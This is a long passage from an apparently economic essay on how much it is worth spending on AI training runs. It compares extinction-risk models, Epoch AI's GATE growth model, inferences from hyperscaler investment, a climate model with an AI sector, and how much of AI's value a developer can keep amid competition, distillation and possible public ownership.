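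The same assumptions limit the value of any amount of wealth. If *γ* is 2, raising a person's consumption from today's level to infinity for one year is worth exactly one year of today's consumption. Consumption would have grown by 2 percent a year anyway, which shrinks the gain in later years. Over all future years, unlimited wealth is worth about 34 years of today's consumption. If the world consumes $75 trillion a year, that is about $2,500 trillion, or 25 times the prize in the example.

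This value falls slowly with delay. Unlimited wealth is worth about three-quarters as much if it arrives in ten years instead of now, about 30 percent as much if it arrives in forty, and still about $130 trillion if it arrives in a century. A world planner could therefore accept much of the economists' case for delay and still assume a prize as large as the example's, as long as AI eventually automates nearly everything and people share the gains. A firm would collect only part of this value, and its shareholders would not wait a century for a return.

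### Extinction risk as part of the payoff

These estimates leave out the risk that AI causes human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs that risk against faster growth, using a simple model in which AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Policymakers' usual figures imply that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. Using AI is worthwhile as long as the growth rate is at least the extinction risk multiplied by this ratio. That threshold is now about 6 percent, below the 10 percent growth rate, so in the model society should go ahead. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, so the threshold rises and at some point society should stop.

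How long society should use the AI depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which *γ* measures. If *γ* is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. If *γ* is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk doubles to 2 percent, it is best never to start at either value of *γ*, because the expected yearly loss from extinction, equivalent to 12 percent of consumption, exceeds the 10 percent yearly growth the AI provides.

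Larger gains from AI can justify more extinction risk, but only up to a point. With *γ* at 2, Jones's figures make a year of life worth 6 units today and at most 7 with unlimited consumption. An immediate jump to unlimited wealth would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, even if consumption would otherwise never grow. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) puts the highest acceptable one-time risk at 2 percent or less for 10 percent growth, when *γ* is 2 or 3. That cutoff rises to about 25 percent if AI also halves death rates, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. The case for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on AI's medical benefits.

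The payoff in the earlier example justifies far less risk. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 1 percent risk of extinction costs Americans more than their $30 trillion share of that payoff. A government that expected that risk, and counted no lives saved, should therefore not pay for the technology at any price.

A government may still expect others to build the technology. For that case, Jones calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* what it should spend on making AI safer. The optimal ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:

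- how strongly the risk responds to spending (at least 0.01, meaning that 1 percent more spending cuts the risk by at least 0.01 percent);
- the size of the risk (1 percent);
- the value of a person's remaining life (180 years of consumption).

Multiplying these gives 1.8 percent. His fuller model assumes that safety work could remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending a year's GDP on it would remove a quarter of the risk. The optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or about $5 trillion a year for the United States. That is about 16 times Cotra's ceiling for a training run.

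The result depends on guesses about the risk and about what safety spending can achieve. With half the risk, optimal spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP. Klement, in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, reports that it falls to 5.9 percent if spending is less effective and rises to 29.5 percent if future generations count. If the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount is zero. But Jones's 1 percent risk is lower than many AI researchers' estimates. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. He told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that the right amount to spend is far more than anyone spends now.

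Bottlenecks make the comparison worse because they delay the large gains but not necessarily the harms. Jones points out in his 2026 essay that a bad actor could do great damage with an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering, by hacking the financial system or a virology lab. The harms could therefore come decades before most of the benefits and would hardly be reduced by discounting.

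## Growth models that calculate how much to invest

The payoff calculations so far took the size and timing of the gains as given. Both depend on investment, and Epoch AI's GATE model calculates investment and growth together. The paper *GATE* (2025) describes how investment produces output in the model.

### From money to output

In GATE, investors spend money to increase effective compute, which is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform multiplied by the efficiency of the software they run. They can buy hardware or fund research on better chips or better software. Studies of past progress find that better algorithms have roughly halved the computation needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. Better software makes every chip already installed more productive, while a better chip design helps only those who buy new chips.

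Two costs slow the buildup. About 30 percent of the hardware stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Faster expansion is also more expensive, because a chip factory takes about two years to build and suppliers can't quickly make more of the equipment it needs. In the model, expansion costs rise more than quadratically with the speed of investment, so a crash program costs far more per chip than a gradual one.

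Part of the compute goes into training, and the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. Below a threshold *E*₀, AI does only the share of tasks *f*₀ that it does today. Above it, the automated share *f* rises with the logarithm of the computation *E*, until at *E*₁ AI can do every task:

*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × log(*E* / *E*₀) / log(*E*₁ / *E*₀)

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore automates the same additional share of tasks. If AI does 10 percent of tasks today, and full automation takes 10,000 times the threshold computation, each tenfold increase adds 22.5 percentage points. Letting a trained model compute for longer on each task can replace some of the training. In the paper's example, using 100 times as much computation per task lets a model automate as many additional tasks as ten times as much training would.

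The rest of the compute runs the trained models. Dividing the compute assigned to a task by the amount needed to match one person gives the number of digital workers on that task. Human and digital workers together perform a combined quantity of tasks *T*, and output *Y* also depends on physical capital *K* and on a fixed factor *F*, such as land:

*Y* = *A* × *T*^(1−*α*−*μ*) × *K*^*α* × *F*^*μ*

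The exponents measure how strongly output depends on each input. *A* stands for all other technology. GATE holds it constant, so growth comes only from adding machines and workers, whether human or digital. Tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gains from automating the rest, which is known as the Baumol effect.

An imaginary planner runs this economy. At each moment the planner divides the world's output among consumption, computing hardware, chip research, software research and other capital, and divides the computing between training and use. The planner tries to maximize the total, over all future time *t*, of

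e^(−(*ρ* − *n*)*t*) × (*c*^(1−*γ*) − 1) / (1 − *γ*)

Here *c* is consumption per person, *n* is the population growth rate, and *ρ* and *γ* have the same meanings as in the Ramsey rule. The planner invests another dollar in AI as long as the later consumption it makes possible is worth more, after discounting, than a dollar consumed today.

### A quarter of world output

Potlogea and Ho ran the model with its default settings and found that optimal AI investment in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. That is about sixty-five times the $381 billion that the five hyperscalers spent that year, and more than four times all private fixed investment in the United States. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model three months earlier, put the figure at 20 percent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, and called it unrealistic.

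These sums cover the whole buildout, including chip factories and research, so they can be compared with the sector's yearly investment but not with Cotra's ceiling.

The planner spends so much because delaying automation forgoes large gains. The $25 trillion is half of the world's yearly wage bill, so if it brought full automation forward by one year, and the gain were as large as the wage bill, the gain would be twice the spending. The spending also has to come before the gains. According to Epoch AI, the planner moves resources out of ordinary capital and into chip factories and data centers while AI still produces little. The planner takes no risk in the default settings, because it knows in advance that enough computing will automate every task.

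Epoch AI built optional add-ons that make the planner more cautious. One is a wedge for research spillovers, which arise because a developer who finds a better algorithm can't stop rivals from learning from it. With a wedge of 10, the planner decides as if each dollar spent on chip or software research had the effect of only ten cents. Another add-on makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. In Potlogea and Ho's version, there is a 50 percent chance that AI never automates more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it can eventually do all of them. The planner can't tell which is true until AI reaches 30 percent.

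The wedge alone barely changed investment in 2025. Adding the uncertainty to the wedge lowered investment to about 15 percent of world output, or roughly $16 trillion, which is still about forty times what the hyperscalers spent.

Both add-ons are milder than they sound. The wedge reduces only the return on research, not the return on chips and data centers, which probably take most of the money. It also differs from the share of gains an investor keeps in the payoff calculation, because the planner still counts every dollar of extra consumption that automation brings to anyone. A firm that kept a tenth of the gains would earn only a tenth of the return on all its spending, including chips. The uncertainty add-on still leaves an even chance that AI will do all human work, though many investors would put the odds much lower, and in its disappointing case AI still automates nearly a third of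 that work.

### Underinvestment or a faulty model

Potlogea and Ho say that they can't fully explain why the world invests so much less than the planner would. Besides spillovers and uncertainty, they suggest several possible reasons:

- Investors may expect regulators to restrict the use of AI, or governments to tax unusually high returns.
- Nobody knows how much it will cost to automate physical work, which needs robots.
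- People may dislike bets whose odds are unknown, expect the future to resemble the present, or copy what other investors do.
- The model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

They still think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they would weigh it against the harms of AI development. GATE's planner counts none of those harms. A planner who counted even a small risk of extinction might invest much less, or nothing.

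Epoch AI also published the economist Ben Golub's referee review of the paper. He called the model an impressive achievement and recommended publication. He didn't discuss the $25 trillion, but several of his criticisms are relevant to it. He wanted the paper to study how investment changes when private returns differ from social ones, and he pointed out that private returns can be higher or lower. Spillovers make firms invest too little. In a market where one winner takes nearly everything, firms may invest too much to claim the monopoly. They also ignore the dangers they create for others, so Golub thought it wasn't obvious that the world does too little AI research.

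Golub also objects that GATE fixes, for the whole simulation, how much human tasks and AI tasks depend on each other. He expects this to change, because AI that starts by doing routine work for experienced staff may later supervise or replace them. He suspects that many of the model's predictions could fail if the relationship changes. He also asks for a better explanation of why larger models would need less computation to do a difficult task, when developers usually charge the most for running their largest ones.

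The GATE paper concedes that a planner who coordinates all investment is a poor description of competing AI firms. It adds that the model produces no wages, prices or interest rates that could help test it. Interest rates would be a demanding test. In the default run, the economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. With the values Jones uses in the Ramsey rule, people who expected their consumption to grow at that rate would want a return of around 50 percent a year to lend money. Wachter and Wachter report an inflation-adjusted yield of 2.7 percent on 30-year US government bonds. Bond investors may be wrong, and a 30-year yield averages over many years, but they clearly don't expect anything like GATE's default run.

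The gap therefore looks mostly like a problem with the model, especially if people read the planner's optimum as a forecast. The planner counts everyone's gains and, by default, is certain of getting them. A firm that expected to keep 10 percent of the gains, and gave full automation a 15 percent chance, would count about one sixty-seventh as much. Its investment wouldn't fall in exact proportion, but a gap of this size could arise without anyone being irrational.

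The planner's costs also look too low. An economy can't move a quarter of its output into chip factories and data centers within a year, and the paper lists the cost of rapid expansion among its most uncertain inputs. But Potlogea and Ho note that some AI researchers find GATE far too conservative, because it doesn't allow AI systems to improve themselves quickly without more hardware.

Some of the gap may be real underinvestment, since spillovers are a standard reason for firms to do too little research. The hyperscalers also plan to roughly double their capital expenditure in 2026, which suggests that in 2025 they either underestimated the payoff or couldn't build faster. But a doubling would close very little of the sixty-five-fold gap. GATE better supports the conditional claim that a planner who was confident that more computing would automate nearly all work, and who saw no serious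 danger in it, should want to invest many times one percent of GDP.

### What firms' spending implies about their expectations

Wachter and Wachter instead take the hyperscalers' investment as given and calculate how much more productive AI would have to become for the spending to pay off. Economists call this revealed preference, which means inferring what people believe or want from what they do.

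Their economy has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. In each, output depends on productivity *z* and capital *K*:

*Y* = *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3)

Firms add capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover the return that investors require and the wear on the equipment. For the AI sector, Wachter and Wachter assume a required return of 15 percent a year after inflation and wear of 25 percent a year. Under this rule, the best capital stock is proportional to productivity, so the growth of the capital stock shows how much productivity growth firms expect. The required return does not affect this inference as long as it stays constant.

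In 2022 the five hyperscalers invested $155 billion. If this only replaced worn-out equipment, their capital stock was $155 billion divided by 0.25, or $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, their actual and expected investment adds up to $2,452 billion. Wachter and Wachter suppose that productivity jumped by a factor *B* just before 2024. In the first year, firms replace a quarter of the old stock and expand to the new one. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new stock. In billions of dollars:

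2,452 = 620 × (*B* − 1 + 0.25) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × *B*

The solution is *B* = 2.69, so firms must expect AI to make the sector about 2.7 times as productive. If the increase were smaller, some of the investment would lose money.

Forecasts and estimates for 2026 and 2027 make up three-quarters of the $2,452 billion. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the same equation would give a factor of about 2.4, and if it fell back to its 2025 level, about 2.0. Because buildings and power supply outlast chips, Wachter and Wachter also try a slower rate of wear, 15 percent a year, and get 2.2. The factor is fairly stable across these cases, but all of them treat the 2022 investment as AI investment. If part of it went into warehouses and offices, the AI capital stock started smaller and the jump must be larger.

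The AI sector's yearly output would rise 2.7-fold by the end of 2027, from about $870 billion to $2.3 trillion. This would add only about 5 percent to GDP, because the sector produced about 3.1 percent of output before the jump. That is still several times what Acemoglu expects from AI over ten years.

Wachter and Wachter then consider further jumps of the same size, with a 50 percent chance of one in 2029 and the same chance of one in 2030. The table gives the results, with investment after 2030 also expressed as a share of 2026 US GDP.

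| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion (1.4%) |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion (3.8%) |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion (10.1%) |

Only the 5 percent figure comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50 percent probability because it expresses the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump happens. The 20 and 58 percent figures are what would follow if firms got the same jump again, and current spending is not evidence of how likely that is. If no further jump arrives, yearly investment falls to less than half of their 2027 estimate, because most of the present spending is a one-time expansion.

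For the years after 2030, they infer the chance of another jump from the stock market. The dividends of the 500 large companies in the S&P index were about 1 percent of share prices in May 2026. If investors want a return of 8 percent a year, they must expect dividends to grow by 7 percent a year forever. A 4 percent yearly chance of another 2.7-fold jump would produce that growth. This step is weak because it assigns the growth expected of all large companies to the AI sector. It also leaves out share buybacks, which raise dividends per share without growth in total profits, so 7 percent is probably too high.

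The method assumes that the firms together are not destroying value. Wachter and Wachter say that it identifies the jump managers believe in but can't establish that the jump has happened. If managers are caught up in a bubble, the 2.7 figure reflects their mistaken beliefs. Rivalry could also inflate the figure, since firms may invest as if they will win market shares that add up to more than the whole market.

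To test the effect of rivalry, they repeat the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required jump is 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. This only partly answers the objection, because a firm that expects to take its rivals' customers will expand even if AI makes nobody more productive, and the calculation can't separate that expectation from a belief in better technology.

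Managers can also invest too little. Wachter and Wachter mention risk aversion, attachment to existing plans and a preference for a quiet life, and a firm may also hold back to protect a monopoly. If so, the true jump would be larger than the one inferred from spending. Executives' public statements also imply a larger jump. Dario Amodei has described AI as a country of geniuses in a data center, which Wachter and Wachter interpret as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. Reaching that total would take three further jumps, one more than their most extreme case allows.

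The method assumes that the spending is justified and works out what firms would have to believe, so it can't be evidence that it is. Capital expenditure of 3.4 percent of US GDP in 2027 makes sense if firms expect one large improvement in a small sector and a gain of about 5 percent for the economy. They don't have to expect AI to automate most work. Firms that do expect transformative AI should want to spend considerably more, provided they could survive being wrong.

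### A climate model with an AI sector

A planner's model can produce smaller numbers than GATE's. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added an AI sector to DICE, a model economists use to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. In their version, DICE-AI, the planner decides each year how much output to invest in AI. The investment speeds up productivity growth and automates a larger share of tasks, but it also raises emissions, and the resulting warming reduces output.

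In one modeled future, AI resembles earlier information technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year in the second half of the century. Without AI, the model has growth slowing to 1.8 percent by 2100. In the other future, AI resembles the industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 percent by 2100.

| Model and assumptions | Year | AI investment as a share of world output |
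|---|---|---|
| GATE, default | 2025 | 24% |
| GATE, with wedge and uncertainty | 2025 | about 15% |
| DICE-AI, like information technology | 2050 | 2.0% |
| DICE-AI, like information technology | 2100 | 3.3% |
| DICE-AI, like the industrial revolution | 2100 | 5.1% |
| Five hyperscalers, actual | 2025 | 0.4% |
| Five hyperscalers, forecast | 2026 | 0.7% |

The DICE-AI figures assume that governments do little about climate change. Warming then damages the economy in which AI would be useful, which lowers the return on AI investment. In the industrial-revolution case, warming reaches 4.2°C by 2100, and climate costs cancel about a quarter of AI's economic gains. If governments hold warming to 2°C, the optimal share in 2100 rises from 5.1 to 12.7 percent. In the information-technology case it rises only from 3.3 to 3.7 percent. The limit raises the optimal share, even though AI adds to emissions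 and a strict limit makes them expensive, because protecting future output matters more.

The difference between DICE-AI and GATE comes mainly from what each assumes AI can do. DICE-AI uses historical examples to fix how much growth AI can deliver, so extra spending can't buy anything like full automation, whereas in GATE enough spending always does. GATE's planner also invests most heavily before AI produces much, to bring automation forward, while in DICE-AI's information-technology case, ignoring climate damage, the optimal investment share falls at first and later rises.

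The lowest investment share in DICE-AI's results is two percent of world output, for AI that resembles the computers and networks of past decades. That is still above current spending. At today's output it would be about $2 trillion a year, between two and three times what the hyperscalers plan to invest in 2026.

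## How much of the value an investor would keep

Unlike the planner in these growth models, an investor counts only the share of an AI system's value that the investor keeps. In the running example, the prize is $100 trillion and a run adds 10 percentage points to the chance of achieving it. The most a firm should pay for that run rises from $200 billion (0.6 percent of US GDP) if it keeps 2 percent of the value to $2 trillion (6.3 percent) if it keeps 20 percent. The run's value to the firm equals Cotra's ceiling when the firm keeps a little over 3 percent.

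### What innovators have kept in the past

The usual benchmark is William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), which concluded that producers captured only a minuscule fraction of the gains from new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Schumpeterian profits are what a firm earns from an innovation beyond the normal return on its investment and risk. The less a firm can hold on to the gains from a better method, the less its profits rise and the more its prices fall, which passes the gains to its customers.

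William Nordhaus's model depends on how fast innovation raises productivity, how much of the gain the innovator captures in the first year, and how fast that share shrinks as patents expire and competitors imitate or improve on the idea. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, he estimated that innovators capture 7 percent of the gain in the first year and that this share shrinks by 20 percent a year. Over the whole life of an innovation, he estimated, they keep about 2.2 percent.

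A simple formula shows how the numbers fit together. If society's gain lasts forever and the discount rate is *r*, the innovator's share of the present value is

*a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*)

Nordhaus's "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy" estimates that innovators keep about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations. It puts their share of the gain at about 7 percent in the first year, shrinking by about 20 percent a year after that. If the yearly gain is constant and the discount rate is 8 percent, these numbers give an overall share of 2 percent, close to the paper's estimate. To keep 20 percent of the total value at the same rate of shrinkage, an innovator would have to capture 70 percent of the gain in the first year.

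Nordhaus used his estimate to explain the technology bubble of the late 1990s. Suppose computing, software and telecommunications made up 5 percent of the economy, and their productivity growth jumped from 5 to 15 percent a year. If firms kept 90 percent of the gains, their value would rise by $6 trillion, which is close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. On his estimates it should have risen by only $400 billion. He blamed the bubble on the alchemist fallacy, the belief that someone who learned to turn lead into gold would become immensely rich, when in fact gold would soon be as common and cheap as lead.

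At 2.2 percent, the run in the example is worth $220 billion to the investor, or 0.7 percent of GDP. His figure averages very different industries, though. Weather forecasters keep almost nothing because their knowledge is public, while drug companies with strong patents may keep a large fraction. He found some evidence that technology firms keep even less than average, because imitators follow quickly and information costs little to reproduce. The same is true of a trained model, which anyone with its weights can copy for almost nothing.

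Few firms can afford to train a leading model, which should slow imitation. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep 2.2 percent of the social value of their innovations also leaves out the normal return on investment. A developer deciding whether to pay for a training run has to count that return, because it helps repay the cost. The comparable share for AI is therefore somewhat higher than 2.2 percent, even if AI is an average innovation.

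### How long a lead lasts

A developer can charge a high price for a model only while nobody else offers one as good. Suppose it collects all the gains until a rival matches its model, and none afterward. If the gains arrive at a steady rate forever, the length of its lead determines the share it keeps. The table uses the 8 percent discount rate from the earlier examples.

| Length of the lead | Share kept | Worth of a run that adds 10 points | Worth of a run that adds 5 points |
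|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | $200 billion (0.6% of US GDP) | $100 billion (0.3%) |
| 8 months | 5% | $500 billion (1.6%) | $250 billion (0.8%) |
| 16 months | 10% | $1 trillion (3.2%) | $500 billion (1.6%) |
| 35 months | 20% | $2 trillion (6.3%) | $1 trillion (3.2%) |

These shares don't account for the gains customers would keep even during the lead, or for gains starting small while firms adopted the technology, and both would lower them. A developer would also still earn something after rivals caught up, which would raise them.

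Recent leads have been short. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the top score passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google again in February 2026, and back to OpenAI in March. The longest lead that ended in this period, OpenAI's from August to November 2025, lasted almost fifteen weeks, which would be worth about 2 percent in the terms of the table above. Most new leaders were ahead by less than two points, and the scores have margins of error several points wide, so the order is uncertain, but none of these developers was far ahead. Anthropic was close behind, with a model that scored within a point of the one OpenAI released on the same day in February.

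Open-weight models provide cheaper competition because their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run it. Many companies can then sell access to the same model, which pushes its price toward the cost of running it. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average, and it measured a gap of four months for the first months of 2026. A developer with a four-month lead over freely available models would keep about 2.5 percent of the value.

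The real gap may be longer. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of furniture assembly and six to seven months in hacking skills. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that the real gap is almost twice what the public ones show. That would raise four months to almost eight, and 2.5 percent to almost 5.

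Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, adds that the standard tests run models in a simple setup, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. But open models are becoming useful for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two of them, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

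### How rivals catch up

Followers catch up with much less computing than the leaders have. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers can partly rely on the leaders' ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers released similar models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, sometimes using several times less computing.

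Followers also train their models on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). Distilling DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones took about 4 billion. The smaller copies are less capable, however. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent, one copy scored 62.1 percent, and the smallest copy scored 33.8 percent.

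Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation reduces the computing a follower needs several-fold, which isn't enough to close a tenfold gap. Copying ideas does even less to close it, because leaders copy followers as well. So a large lead in computing probably protects a developer from followers with far less of it, but it doesn't protect the developer from rivals with similar budgets, which took the top score from each other in 2025 and 2026.

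### Falling prices

Customers have received most of the gains from any given level of AI ability. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score fell on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold each year. Across all the scores examined, the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, though the fastest declines were recent and may not continue. After a 40-fold fall, the developer collects a fortieth as much for an answer that is worth the same to the customer. The developer's profit margin may be unchanged, because the answer also costs less to produce, but it keeps a much smaller share of the value.

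The newest models have held their price better. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026) uses prices for several hundred models and finds that token prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of model and every 1.55 years for the middle class. These declines are slower than those Epoch AI measured because the models in each class also improve. Flagship models show no steady decline in price, and models that reason at length cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

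A developer can earn a premium as long as it keeps producing the best model, but each new model needs another training run. The premium also depends on customers needing the best model. Mozilla's chief technology officer said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

### How a developer could keep more

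An investor would keep more of the value mainly by having a lead that grows. A developer with the best model can use it to speed up its research and build a still better model. Epoch AI thinks this effect is perhaps noticeable today but not decisive, and expects that to change within a few years. A developer that reached transformative AI this way might stay ahead for the three years or so that a 20 percent share requires. The open-weight lag lengthened from three months to four, but this is weak evidence for such a lead, because the increase is small and the frequent changes in which developer is ahead suggest that several were speeding up together.

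Scarce computing could also keep prices high. If there are too few chips to serve every customer, a rival with an equally good model can't take the leader's business, and neither has to sell near cost. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which may be one reason flagship prices haven't fallen. But the extra profit from a shortage goes to whoever controls the chips, so a developer that rents its computing may have to hand most of that profit to the chipmaker or the data-center owner. The shortage also ends if construction catches up with demand.

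A developer could also use its system to do the work itself instead of selling access. In the earlier example of AI that works for a tenth of current wages, competition left customers with $45 trillion a year. A single developer doing that work could charge slightly less than human workers and keep most of that sum. Rivals could not train on the system's answers, because outsiders would never see them.

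That developer would need factories, licenses and customers in every industry it wanted to profit from, and it would have to finance them without the income from selling access to its model. So far developers have mostly chosen to sell access. Epoch AI lists the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI up to May 2026 as available to paying programmers. One exception in its table is Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, a research system that it marks as unreleased.

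*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, assumes that a few dominant firms will take most of the market. That assumption fits the evidence from 2025 and 2026 poorly for individual models, though it could fit the leading developers as a group, which has stayed ahead of everyone else. For a single firm, keeping 2 to 5 percent of the value matches recent leads much better than keeping 20 percent. A firm could justify buying a run that costs several percent of GDP only if the recent pattern changed greatly.

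### Taxes, regulation and public ownership

A firm that did keep 20 percent of the gains would own $20 trillion, almost two-thirds of a year's US GDP. Governments would probably try to take some of it. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a public investment fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that leading AI companies each give the government a 5 percent stake.

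President Trump has also said he is interested in public stakes. The government took 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* reports that Trump later said he should have asked for more. The government has since pursued many smaller deals, but deals with 22 of the 41 companies listed in the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* were still at the announcement stage.

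Congress may be less willing. Sanders's proposal was poorly received in both parties, and the Democratic senator John Fetterman said it sounded "communist" (Chalfant, 2026, *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms*). Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, but it is unclear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Sanders plans to bring back a bill that would suspend the development of advanced AI (HotNews.ro, *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*). A suspension would be worse for an investor than a tax, because a developer that had already paid for a training run could be left with nothing to sell.

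Milder regulation could shorten or lengthen a developer's lead. If a US regulator delayed a release by three months, the delay would use up most of a four-month lead over open-weight models from abroad. But the same rules could lengthen the lead if they also kept rivals out of the market.

The effect of public ownership depends on when the government takes its stake. If it already owns half the company when the company pays for a training run, it also bears half the cost, so a run that would be worthwhile without public ownership is still worthwhile. A one-time tax like Sanders's would take half of what today's shareholders own, but it need not discourage the next run unless investors expect the government to take another stake.

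A government can wait until the AI works and then take a share of the gains without having paid for any of the run. Suppose a firm expects to keep 10 percent of the gains and sees an even chance that the government will take half of that once the AI works. The firm's expected gain from success falls from $10 trillion to $7.5 trillion, and the most it should pay for the run falls from $1 trillion to $750 billion. If the firm's owners are Americans, the run is still worth the same amount to the United States.

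## What each tenfold increase in training compute adds to the payoff

Whether a larger training run is worth buying depends on how much it raises the chance of success, as well as on the size of the firm's payoff, which is set by the share it keeps. A run that uses ten times the computation costs roughly ten times as much. But nobody knows to within several factors of ten how much computation transformative AI needs, so forecasters usually spread the chance of success over tenfold increases in computation. If they spread it evenly, going from a $1 billion run to a $10 billion run adds as much chance of success as going from $100 billion to $1 trillion, at a hundredth of the extra cost.

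According to Epoch AI, three of the six estimates in Cotra's forecast, which together carry 65 percent of her weight, depend on how much data a model must process before a developer can tell whether a change to it helped. She measured the data by the time a person would take to process it, from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years). Ten times as much time means roughly ten times as much computation. She put 15 percent on times up to 1,000 seconds, 30 percent on times from there to a million seconds, and 20 percent on anything longer. Each range covers three tenfold steps, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about 5, 10 or 7 percentage points of probability, depending on the range. These figures are approximate because they leave out her other estimates and her uncertainty about how fast the brain computes.

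Cotra's colleague Davidson estimated a smaller gain, using a method that mostly ignores how the technology works. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* treats every 1 percent increase in the computation used for the largest training run as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing artificial general intelligence. In its central case, the chance of success by 2036 is 7 percent if the largest run by then costs $100 million, and 13 percent if it costs $100 billion. That is six points for three tenfold increases in spending, or two points each. Two variants that use biological estimates like Cotra's add between two and three points per tenfold increase.

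### The ladder

Suppose the first training run costs $10 billion, each later run costs ten times as much as the one before, and each run has a 10 percent chance of producing transformative AI if the earlier ones failed. Suppose also that success is worth $10 trillion to the payer, as it would be to a firm that kept 10 percent of a $100 trillion payoff.

| Cost of the run | Share of US GDP | Expected payoff | Expected gain |
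|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.03% | $1 trillion | $990 billion |
| $100 billion | 0.3% | $1 trillion | $900 billion |
| $1 trillion | 3.2% | $1 trillion | 0 |
| $10 trillion | 32% | $1 trillion | −$9 trillion |

A larger training run is worth funding until its cost exceeds the value of transformative AI multiplied by the added chance of achieving it. Here the $10 billion and $100 billion runs are easily worth their cost, the $1 trillion run breaks even, and the $10 trillion run costs more than it is worth. Trying smaller runs first is a cheap way to learn even if they don't produce transformative AI, because all the earlier runs together cost about 11 percent of the next one.

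A tenfold change in the prize moves the stopping point by one step. A firm that expects to gain $1 trillion breaks even at a $100 billion training run, and a planner who counts the whole $100 trillion breaks even at $10 trillion. A proportional change in the chance of success added by each step has the same effect. If each step adds two percentage points instead of ten, the original payer breaks even at $200 billion, which is 0.7 of a step lower. People whose estimates of that chance differ fivefold can therefore roughly agree on how many steps to take, although their break-even spending differs fivefold.

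The payoff may arrive in parts, although the ladder treats success as all or nothing. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do a fifth of them by economic value. That is four tenfold steps. If they added equal shares of tasks, each would add another fifth, and a run that fell short of full automation could still repay its cost. The last run would be worth less than the full payoff, because the payer would already have collected part of it.

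### What a failed run says about the next one

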